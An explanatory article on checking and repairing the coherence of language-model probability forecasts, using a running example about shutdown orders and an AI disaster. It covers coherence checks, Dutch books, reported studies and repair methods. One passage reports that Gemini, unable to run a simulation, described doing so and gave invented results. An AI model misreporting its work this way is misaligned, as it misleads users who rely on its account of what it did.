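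Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on questions with known answers, asking them to estimate how often an AI agent succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Most of this accuracy depended on knowing which agents the numbers belonged to. Filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than estimating what would follow an event that has never happened.

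The panels were less reliable further into the future. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, while the human experts' median was 120 mm. For 2300, the models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Agreement with people is also weak evidence of accuracy. In another of the repeated studies, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

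### Accuracy over long periods

Only one branch comes true, so if no shutdown order came by the end of 2028, Metaculus would score the forecaster's 8% and ignore her 25%. A hundred questions like the running example would give only about 30 tests of P(U|c).

On those 30, a calibrated forecaster who says 25% should see U happen about a quarter of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives the same forecasts in many similar cases and is calibrated on both c and "c and U". According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), her forecast for U given c is then calibrated only if it equals the probability of "c and U" divided by the probability of c, here 0.075 / 0.30, or 25%.

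Short-range tests of this kind are possible. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament of conditional questions, ran until the end of 2024, and many of its conditions should have resolved by now. But no published study seems to have scored language models on such a set.

Until enough long-range questions resolve, nobody can measure how accurate models' conditional probabilities are over decades. Builders can already check whether the probabilities are coherent, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did with forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

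## Checking the estimates for contradictions

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, whatever happens in 2040.

So far, the estimates in the running example could not contradict each other, because P(U), 13.1%, was calculated from the other three. Suppose the builder now starts a new conversation and asks the model only how likely the disaster is. Without access to its earlier answers, the model gives 10%.

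### Five checks

The table lists five checks, ordered roughly by the effort they take. Two of them need more answers from the model, so suppose it also gives a 90% chance of no disaster before 2040 and a 7% chance of a disaster before 2035.

| Check | Rule | Running example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | The chances of U and not-U add up to 1 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1 | Pass |
| Lower bound | P(U) is at least the chance of c and U together | 0.10 is above 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 | Pass |
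| Range | P(U) lies between its values on the two branches | 0.10 is between 0.08 and 0.25 | Pass |
| Total probability | P(U) equals the weighted average of the two branches | 0.10 is not 0.131 | Fail |
| Dates | A later deadline never has a lower probability | 0.07 before 2035, 0.10 before 2040 | Pass |

McCaslin and colleagues' survey used the lower bound to decide when to prompt forecasters to revise their estimates. The researchers could not run the total-probability check because they calculated P(U|not-c) instead of asking for it. If a forecaster gave P(U) = 10%, P(c) = 30% and P(U|c) = 25%, they would have calculated P(U|not-c) as 3.6%. If she actually believed it was 8%, her estimates would still have passed the lower-bound check, and she would not have found out that her beliefs conflicted.

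The range check is good at finding misread questions. If a model made the simulated ransomware experts' mistake and answered 7.5% instead of 25%, the two branches would be 7.5% and 8%, and a P(U) of 10% would be impossible because it is higher than both. The contradictory Manifold prices for the extinction question broke the same rule.

Total probability is the strictest test of a single crux, since any answer that fails the lower-bound or range test also fails this one. The test works for cruxes as well as for U. With the second crux, for example, the builder could ask for the overall chance that an AI system copies itself and compare the answer with the 29% the tree implies.

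The dates check takes the most work because someone has to write another version of the question for every deadline. It applies to questions about whether something happens *before* a date, but not to questions about whether something is true *on* a date, since a government that holds power in 2030 may have lost it by 2035. A similar rule covers thresholds, so a disaster with over 10,000 deaths can't be more likely than one with over 1,000.

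### How big is the contradiction?

The gap in the running example is 3.1 percentage points. Researchers often measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. The log-odds are −2.20 for 10% and −1.89 for 13.1%, so the gap is about 0.31. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%, which suits a tree about rare events.

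Betting gives another way to see what is wrong. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell bets at her own probabilities. A bettor could make these trades with her:

- Buy a ticket from her for $10 that pays $100 if the disaster happens.
- Sell her a similar $100 ticket for $25, with a refund if no shutdown order comes.
- Sell her another for $8, with a refund if an order does come.
- Sell her a ticket for $5.10 that pays $17 if an order comes.

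Whether or not the order comes, one of the two refundable tickets stays in force and cancels the ticket the bettor bought. If the order comes, the bettor collects $25 and $5.10 and pays $10 and $17. If it doesn't, the bettor collects $8 and $5.10 and pays $10. The bettor makes $3.10 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book, and someone can make one against any forecaster whose probabilities are incoherent.

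Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4, a test that psychologists had used on people. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero, but those with more added terms tended to come out too high. This would happen if the models pulled all their estimates toward 50%, since the errors would cancel only in sums with equal numbers of each. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

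A bias toward 50% is a serious problem for rare events, and the total-probability check can easily miss it. Suppose the running example's original numbers are right, but a model moves each one a tenth of the way to 50%. P(c) becomes 32%, and the two branches become 27.5% and 12.2%. The tree then implies a P(U) of 17.1%, and the model would give 16.8% if asked directly. These figures differ by only 0.3 points, but both are about four points too high.

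The error would show up if the model were also asked for the probability that a shutdown order and a disaster both happen. It would give 11.8%, but multiplying its estimates of 32% and 27.5% gives only 8.8%.

Some evidence suggests that this joint check is worth the extra call. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight models, using questions that resolved in mid-2024. The more coherent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. For the joint check, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the total probability check, it was only 0.20 and −0.11, although a different measure of the same contradictions gave 0.77 and 0.06. The pull toward 50% may explain part of the difference.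 But the researchers tested few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

### How much disagreement to tolerate

A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so a builder has to allow some disagreement between estimates. Paleka and colleagues set their tolerance at about the inconsistency of giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. They measured inconsistency in two ways. The first is the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where prices move with each trade. The second compares the inconsistency with the noise expected if the forecaster had estimated each probability by sampling 400 possible worlds.

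For total probability, the second measure is

gap / √(a(1 − a) + d²b(1 − b) + (1 − d)²e(1 − e) + (b − e)²d(1 − d) + 0.001)

where a is the direct P(U), d is P(c), and b and e are P(U|c) and P(U|not-c). The running example scores 0.031 / 0.387, or 0.080. The limit is 0.129, so this contradiction would count as acceptable noise. In fact, any direct answer between about 8.4% and 19% would pass. At the low end, that is hardly stricter than the range check, which accepts anything above 8%.

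This tolerance is too loose for a tree about rare disasters, because 13.1% is nearly a third more than 10%. Even so, models often exceeded it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the total-probability check on 47% of question sets from forecasting platforms and 45% of those from news articles.

### Separating noise from lasting contradictions

The most detailed recent evidence on total probability comes from Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested seven models on the same 1,590 prompts. Each prompt contained records and a question about them. In one example, three sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close, and the records show how reliable such sources usually are. The crux is whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless. Given the records, the correct answers are a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful, an 11.4% chance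 of closure if it is, and a 37.4% chance if it isn't. Together they imply a 30.7% chance of closure.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, then compared the direct answer with the one implied by the other answers. Other prompts involved inspection logs for faulty machines, or claims that are true only if several smaller claims are. Some prompts gave every probability, while others used words such as "usually".

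| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, points | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
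| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The running example's gap of 0.31 would exceed the average gap for every model except Haiku. GPT and Opus were too close to rank, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

To find out how much of each gap was noise, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Suppose three wordings of the running example's direct question give 10%, 14% and 16%, while the tree stays at 13.1%. The gaps are −0.31, +0.08 and +0.23, which average to zero. The model's answers are unstable, but averaging them removes the gap. If the three wordings give 9%, 10% and 11%, the average gap is still −0.31, and asking again won't remove it.

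An average of three answers still contains some noise, so Potash subtracted it:

(persistent gap)² = average of (each question's mean gap)² − (rewording noise)² / 3

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent gap was more than twice as large. GLM's contradictions came mostly from unstable answers, while many of Gemini's remained under every wording. DeepSeek's estimates were almost exactly coherent on most questions but badly off on a few. Its persistent gap is larger than its average gap because squaring gives those few questions more weight and the two figures come from different sets of questions.

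These estimates are rough because they are based on 83 comparisons per model. Only GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku had persistent gaps statistically distinguishable from zero. Opus's estimate of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14.

Most of the persistent gaps varied from question to question, so a builder can't remove them by adding a fixed correction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's were lower.

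The models were nearly coherent on the simpler questions when the prompt stated every probability. They did worst when the evidence was verbal and several claims all had to be true, with an average gap of 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. A tree about AI disasters is more like these questions than the simple calculations.

### What a gap says about accuracy

The prompts had known correct answers, so Potash could also check whether incoherent answers were less accurate, and for every model they were. The correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large where the gap exceeded 0.5 as where it was at most 0.1, though GPT had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus only four.

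Part of this link follows from arithmetic. If one method gives 10% and another gives 13.1%, at least one of them must be 0.15 log-odds or more from the truth. The gap between the estimates is still useful as a warning, because a builder can calculate it without knowing the answer.

A contradiction doesn't show which number to change. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, the figure implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku, the implied figure was closer only 28% of the time. DeepSeek's direct answers were also usually better, and its worst errors were in the equivalent of P(c), not in the conditional probabilities. Over all the questions, the implied figure was closer less than half the time for every model. A builder therefore shouldn't assume that the implied 13.1% is better than the direct 10% just because it took more work.

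Longer reasoning didn't make the estimates more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while DeepSeek wrote over 30 times as much as either and came third. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within the same model. The wordings that produced more reasoning didn't produce more coherent estimates.

A smaller test measured whether models could distinguish seeing an event from causing it, which Xun's small models had often failed to do. Each model read tables of battery tests and estimated what would happen if someone imposed a charging method, not just what had happened to batteries charged that way. The seven models were almost perfectly coherent. DeepSeek and GLM made one mistake each, both times giving the observed rate. DeepSeek answered 67% when the correct figure was 60.5%. The test used only five tables, so it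 is encouraging but limited evidence that newer models can distinguish the two questions.

All of these prompts supplied the evidence, so separate conversations started from the same facts. In open forecasting, two conversations may recall or find different facts, and nobody knows the correct answer. It is reasonable to infer that large gaps also mark unreliable forecasts there, though the gaps are probably larger. Potash also treated every answer below 1% as 1%, which would need changing for very unlikely events because it would hide a contradiction between 0.1% and 0.9%.

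### Separate conversations and one conversation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on variations of questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Ten pairs of questions covered an event and its opposite, and another ten pairs worded the same event in two ways. Ten more sets each covered six increasingly demanding thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price closing below $150, $140 and so on.

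When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the tests produced contradictions for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 90% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $140, but only an 80% chance that they would close below $150. When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of the tests for Gemini and to one test in 30 for Gemma.

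The rates for separate conversations are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted any deviation, even a single point, and did not separate noise from lasting contradictions. Some pairs also don't match exactly. Elon Musk being "removed" as Tesla's chief executive is not the opposite of his still holding the job in January, because he could resign. A court can "block" a rule temporarily without striking it down. But neither problem explains why the probabilities of a blockade and of no blockade added up to 123%.

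On the yes-and-no check, the probabilities from Potash's models typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, even when the models gave them in separate conversations. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models are much less coherent when they have to supply the evidence themselves.

Filbry and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning, which Potash did not do. In a task about identifying fictional proteins from measurements, the correct probability for one protein was 96.7%. Gemma gave 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. So some reasoning can help a lot with calculations, even if more of it doesn't make answers more coherent. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini had no way to run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. When it had access to code, it came close to the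 correct answer. For the same reason, a builder should do the tree's arithmetic in code.

The improvement within one conversation doesn't necessarily mean the estimates are more accurate. Once a model has put a blockade at 35%, it can get 65% for no blockade by subtraction, without reasoning about Taiwan. If the question about no blockade had come first, it might have answered 88%, and then 12% for a blockade. Both pairs add up to 100%, but the first makes a blockade almost three times as likely as the second.

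A model that can see the tree's estimates of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.08 can calculate a P(U) of 13.1% from them, so its answer is not an independent estimate. The estimates would still be consistent if both conditional probabilities were ten times too high. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails, which is coherent but wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including yes-and-no and total probability. That forecaster would fail the joint check, which requires an answer of 25% (50% of 50%).

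Asking in separate conversations does not guarantee accuracy either. Even where the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers from Potash's models were on average 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds from the truth. But agreement between answers that could not influence each other is at least some evidence of accuracy, because the model did not calculate one from the other.

To use contradictions as a warning, a builder should therefore ask for P(U) and each of the tree's probabilities in separate conversations, preferably in three wordings each. The running example would need twelve calls, or fifteen with the joint question. If the averaged answers still disagree, the builder has to repair them before ranking the cruxes. With a P(U) of 10% and branches of 25% and 8%, for example, learning the answer to c would appear to increase uncertainty about U on average, which is impossible for coherent estimates.

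## Repairing contradictory estimates

In the running example, the model's direct answer for P(U) is 10%, but its other answers imply 13.1%. Coherentization keeps all the estimates and changes each slightly, by finding the coherent set of probabilities nearest to the original set. The builder could instead discard one of the two figures, but in Potash's tests no model's implied figure was usually better than its direct answer, and a direct answer may draw on knowledge that the tree leaves out.

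### Repairing the running example

Suppose the builder is happy with P(c) = 0.30 and wants to repair the other three estimates. Call the repaired values a for P(U), x for P(U|c) and y for P(U|not-c). The least-squares repair makes this sum as small as possible:

(a − 0.10)² + (x − 0.25)² + (y − 0.08)², where a = 0.30x + 0.70y

1. The gap to close is 0.131 − 0.10 = 0.031.
2. Raising a by one point closes the gap by one point. Lowering x by one point closes it by only 0.30 points, and lowering y by one point closes it by 0.70.
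3. The cheapest repair moves each estimate in proportion to its effect on the gap. If a rises by t, then x falls by 0.30t and y falls by 0.70t. Together they close t + 0.09t + 0.49t = 1.58t.
4. Setting 1.58t equal to 0.031 gives t = 0.0196.

P(U) therefore rises to 0.120, while P(U|c) falls to 0.244 and P(U|not-c) falls to 0.066. These figures are coherent because 0.30 × 0.244 + 0.70 × 0.066 equals 0.120 within rounding error.

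This repair weights all three estimates equally. If the builder trusts the direct answer more, it can weight that answer's squared change four times as heavily as each of the others. The direct answer then moves only a quarter as far for the same t, so the three changes together close the gap by 0.25t + 0.09t + 0.49t = 0.83t. Setting this equal to the full gap gives t = 0.0373. P(U) rises only to 0.109, while P(U|c) falls to 0.239 and P(U|not-c) to 0.054.

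The choice of weights also affects how important the crux looks. In the model's original estimates, a disaster was 3.1 times as likely after a shutdown order as without one. The ratio rises to 3.7 after the equal-trust repair and to 4.4 when the direct answer counts four times as much, although neither repair adds any information about shutdown orders.

### The general method

Any coherent set of estimates comes from a single list of probabilities, one for each combination of answers. None can be negative, and they must add up to 1. The running example has four combinations, and after the equal-trust repair their probabilities are 0.073 for an order and a disaster, 0.227 for an order alone, 0.046 for a disaster alone and 0.654 for neither. To repair a larger tree, a program searches for the list whose implied estimates are closest to the model's original estimates across all the questions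 it answered.

Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed this for panels of human forecasters in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, calling it the "coherent approximation principle". Osherson, Lane and colleagues had already tried the idea on students' estimates of the weather in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but there were coherent probabilities close to the ones they gave.

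The method also works when forecasters skip questions, whereas averaging can then give contradictory estimates. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two events and three forecasters, each of whom is coherent but skips one question. The average of the available answers is 10% for the second event and 20% for both events together, which is impossible. A later paper from the same group, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, develops the method for experts who answer only the questions they feel able to answer. This would suit a tree whose experts each see only a few of the cruxes.

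Squared error is a questionable measure of distance for rare events, because it treats a move from 1% to 2% like a move from 50% to 51%. Suppose P(c) is 30%, the model gives 20% with an order and 0.5% without one, and its direct answer is 1%. The least-squares repair cuts the 0.5% to zero, so the tree now treats a disaster without an order as impossible. KL divergence avoids this, since it never reduces a probability to zero unless it was zero already. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) uses KL divergence to combine conditional tables that don't fit together. For each link it measures

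β × KL(repaired table, original table)

and then chooses the joint distribution with the smallest total. The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the repair respects that link.

The table compares four repairs of the running example, all with P(c) fixed at 30%. The KL repair weights each branch by its probability, which moves all three estimates by about 0.16 in log-odds, roughly half the original gap of 0.31.

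| Estimates | P(U) | P(U) with an order | P(U) without an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 25.0% | 8.0% |
| Least squares, equal trust | 12.0% | 24.4% | 6.6% |
| Least squares, direct answer counts four times as much | 10.9% | 23.9% | 5.4% |
| Least squares, direct answer counts a quarter as much | 12.7% | 24.8% | 7.5% |
| KL divergence, equal trust | 11.5% | 22.2% | 6.9% |

A tree with ten cruxes and one ultimate question has 2,048 combinations of answers, which a computer can easily handle, but thirty questions have over a billion. Repairing a large set of estimates is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Predd and colleagues therefore enforce coherence only within small groups, such as two events and their combination. Their program repairs one group at a time and cycles through the groups repeatedly, because each repair can disturb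 earlier ones. On five sets of human forecasts, the estimates settled within ten rounds. The largest set, with 1,598 events, took about 10 seconds on a computer of the time, while Osherson and Vardi's search method had taken hours.

In a tree, a node and the nodes with arrows leading into it form a natural group. The estimates can be coherent within every group but not across the whole tree. Suppose three events each have an estimated 50% chance and no two can happen together. Any two of these estimates are coherent, but all three add up to 150%, and the total for events that exclude each other can't exceed 100%.

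### What a repair guarantees

There is a mathematical argument for repairing contradictory estimates. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of event probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, while no set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of a disaster before 2035 and a 10% chance of one before 2040. These estimates are incoherent because any disaster before 2035 is also before 2040. The nearest coherent forecast is 15% for both. The penalty below is the sum of the two squared errors, so lower is better.

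| Outcome | Original: 20% and 10% | Repaired: 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster before 2035 | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| First disaster between 2035 and 2040 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| No disaster before 2040 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The proof is easiest to see on a graph with the 2035 forecast on one axis and the 2040 forecast on the other. Each of the three outcomes is a corner of the unit square, such as (0, 1) if the first disaster comes after 2035 but by 2040. The coherent forecasts fill the triangle between these corners, and the point (0.20, 0.10) lies outside it. Moving to the nearest point of the triangle brings the forecast closer to all three corners. The squared distance to a corner is the penalty for that outcome, so the penalty falls whichever outcome occurs.

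The theorem holds for any continuous "proper" scoring rule, one under which forecasters expect to do best by stating their real beliefs. Each rule has its own measure of distance, so a least-squares repair is guaranteed to help only under squared error. The 2007 proof also assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that this assumption is stricter than necessary.

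The guaranteed gain may be tiny. Under squared error, the total error falls by at least the squared distance the forecast moved, which here is only 0.005. The guarantee covers only the total, so the repair can worsen a single estimate, even the one the builder mainly cares about, such as P(U). For example, if no disaster happens, the 2040 forecast was better at 10% than at 15%.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the repaired numbers are accurate. If the true chances were 1% and 2%, a forecast of 15% for both would be far too high. Other coherent forecasts could be worse than the incoherent original. For example, forecasts of 80% and 90% would be worse if no disaster happened.

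The theorem is about the probabilities of events, so it also doesn't cover conditional probabilities such as P(U|c), which are scored only if c happens. Suppose the penalty in the running example is the squared error of P(U) plus that of whichever conditional estimate applies. The equal-trust repair then lowers the penalty in both outcomes with a disaster but raises it slightly in the two without one, from 0.0725 to 0.0739 if there was an order and from 0.0164 to 0.0187 if there wasn't.

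No repair that holds P(c) at 0.30 can improve this score in all four outcomes. To make a sure profit from these estimates, the bettor had to bet on the shutdown order as well as the disaster, and a repair that is sure to help must likewise change P(c). For example, lowering P(c) to 0.297, P(U|c) to 0.235 and P(U|not-c) to 0.065, while raising P(U) to 0.115, reduces the total penalty, including the penalty for c, by about 0.0005 in every outcome.

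Another way to get the guarantee is to repair the probabilities of events and then calculate the conditional probabilities from them. The model's answers imply a 7.5% chance of an order and a disaster, and a 5.6% chance of a disaster without an order. These should add up to P(U), but they exceed it by 3.1 points. The least-squares repair splits that gap equally among the three probabilities, raising P(U) to 11.0% and lowering the other two to 6.5% and 4.6%. Dividing those two by the chance of each branch gives a conditional probability of disaster of 21.6% with an order and 6.5% without one. The theorem covers the repaired event probabilities but not these conditional ones.

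### How much repair has helped people

The gains for human forecasts have been much larger than the guaranteed minimum. Predd and colleagues used five sets of forecasts in which each person judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as one stock rising and another not. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Subject and forecasters | Raw | Each person repaired separately | Everyone averaged | Everyone repaired together |
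|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, 47 business students | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators, 31 students | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game, 29 fans | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game, 36 fans | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Property and pollution, 17 homeowners | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the Brier score by 9–19%. The theorem predicts that the score will fall, but not by how much. The repaired forecasts were also better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, which the theorem does not guarantee. Repairing the whole panel together beat a simple average by 3–14%.

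Even after repair, the homeowners and the students forecasting stocks had average Brier scores above 0.25, the score anyone would get by answering 50% to every question.

The size of a repair can also show whose forecasts to trust. Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), repaired each person's estimates, then gave more weight to people whose estimates needed less change. In two studies, this improved on a simple average by up to 30%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the results significantly more accurate than repair without weights.

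Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compared several ways to set the weights. One of them is

weight = e^(−β × distance)

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and β sets how severely the weight punishes incoherence. In the running example, the equal-trust repair moves the estimates by a distance of 0.025. With β at 10, the model's answers would get a weight of 0.78, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent set. With β at 100, they would get only 0.08.

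Collins and colleagues reanalyzed data from Karvetski and colleagues, in which 58 students judged sets of related claims, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or either of them was the first person on the moon. Weighting the students' judgments by coherence reduced the average error by 21.4% at best. Severe weights gave larger average gains but beat the simple average slightly less often, because they sometimes gave more influence to people who were coherent and certain but wrong. Coherence on one topic was a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

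Weighting helped more when the related claims were far apart in the questionnaire. People who saw them one after another could make their estimates consistent without knowing the answer, so coherence was better evidence of knowledge when the claims were separated. This is also a good reason to collect a model's estimates in separate conversations before repairing them.

The same study extended the method to conditional probabilities, apparently for the first time. In these experiments, 2,858 people used statistics about two species of turtle to estimate the missing probabilities, and coherence weighting improved accuracy again. However, unlike the chance of an AI disaster, the correct answers could be calculated from the given figures with Bayes' rule, so anyone who reasoned coherently was also likely to be right.

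### Repairing models' forecasts

The evidence for models is more mixed. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster on top of GPT-4o mini. For each question, it writes logically related questions and gets the model's forecasts for all of them. It then finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and returns the new probability for the original question.

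Gemini's two answers about Taiwan, for example, implied blockade probabilities of 35% and 12%. ArbitrageForecaster's rule would take their midpoint in log-odds, about 21%.

The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to repair them, especially after several rounds of repair. The improvement was largest for the check on the probabilities of an event and its opposite, and smallest for total probability, the check that matters most for a tree. The forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

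This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the total score for a whole set of repaired forecasts, because ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one number from each set. For the same reason, its forecasts can still conflict. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of a question, the system may repair the first with the second, giving about 55%, and the second with the third, giving about 65%. A builder can avoid this by repairing all the tree's estimates together.

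*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports a modest gain from such joint repairs. They lowered the Brier score by 5.5%, from 0.220 to 0.208, averaged over four models and four of the types of check from Paleka and colleagues. Using only one sampled answer per question did almost as well.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set barely improved them. The paper argues that this repair ignores the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. Two related forecasts may contradict each other because each rests on facts that the other lacks. When a model reconciled the forecasts by considering all of their evidence together, the Brier score fell from 0.1517 to between 0.137 and 0.139, an improvement of 8–10%.

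A model's internal representations may contain better probabilities than the ones it states. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them in Gemma 2 9B, using questions about dice. They trained a second network to compress the model's internal representation of each question to ten numbers. The training required that flipping the sign of the first number turn the representation of an event, such as rolling a 5, into that of its opposite. They then read this number as the event's log-odds. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

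On new questions, the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to totals that differed from 100% by an average of 13.7 points. Probabilities recovered from the model's internals reduced the average difference to 3.8 points but were no more accurate. Dividing each stated probability by the sum of the pair reduced it to 0.2 points. The internal method therefore did not beat simple arithmetic, and it works only with models whose internals can be inspected. So far, it also handles only an event and its opposite, not the conditional probabilities in a tree.

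A simpler change to the prompt worked better. When Zhu and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and let the model reason before answering, its probabilities became more coherent and more accurate. The test changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

Developers could also train models to produce estimates that need less repair. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for incoherence during training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might learn to score well on a measure of coherence without forecasting any better.

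### When to ask again instead

Repair works poorly when the model has misread a question. Suppose it misreads the question about P(U|c) and answers 7.5%. If the other branch is 8% and the direct answer for P(U) is 10%, the least-squares repair gives 7.9% with an order, 9.0% without one and 8.6% overall. These estimates are coherent, but they make U slightly less likely with a shutdown order than without one. The builder should therefore recheck the prompt whenever P(U) falls outside the range of its two branches.

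Removing irrelevant details from the prompt is easy and may also reduce contradictions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* found that such details could make forecasts ten times as incoherent.

If the answers simply vary from one run to the next, the builder can average several runs and repair whatever contradiction remains. The order of these steps can matter, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) discusses. Suppose one run gives a 20% chance of a disaster before 2035 and 10% before 2040, while another gives 5% and 15%. Averaging first gives 12.5% for both dates, which needs no repair. Repairing the first run to 15% for both dates and then averaging gives 10% and 15%. For runs of the same model, averaging first seems better, because random errors can cancel before the builder repairs them as if they were real contradictions.

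If a gap remains after averaging, it probably has a cause that the builder can find. In the running example, the conversation about P(U) may have covered a new safety treaty, while the one about shutdown orders covered accidents at power plants. The builder can start a new conversation, provide both sets of facts but not the earlier probabilities, and ask for the estimates again.

No study has established how large a gap should prompt the builder to ask again. One reasonable rule is to do so if the repair would change any estimate by more than rewording the question does. The equal-trust repair lowers P(U|not-c) from 8% to 6.6%. If three wordings had given 6%, 8% and 10%, that change would be well within the variation caused by rewording. If all three had given 8%, the builder should look for the missing evidence before applying the repair.

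## Ranking questions by value of information

After the equal-trust repair, the running example has a P(c) of 30% and a disaster probability of 12.0% overall, 24.4% with a shutdown order and 6.6% without one. The builder can now calculate the crux's value of information (VOI) and compare it with that of other cruxes. The entropy and KL divergence formulas for VOI give the same answer only if the estimates are coherent.

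### The two formulas

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes/no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to zero as the probability moves to 0% or 100%. At 12.0%, it is 0.528 bits.

The entropy formula subtracts the average uncertainty after the answer from the uncertainty before it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − P(not-c) × H(P(U|not-c))

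For the running example, this is 0.528 − 0.30 × 0.802 − 0.70 × 0.352, or 0.041 bits.

KL divergence measures how far a forecast moves. If it moves from p to r, the divergence is

KL(r, p) = r log₂(r / p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r) / (1 − p))

The KL formula averages this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not-c) × KL(P(U|not-c), P(U))

This also gives 0.041 bits, although the two measures differ for each answer taken alone.

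| Answer | Chance | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 30% | −0.274 | 0.085 |
| No order | 70% | 0.176 | 0.023 |
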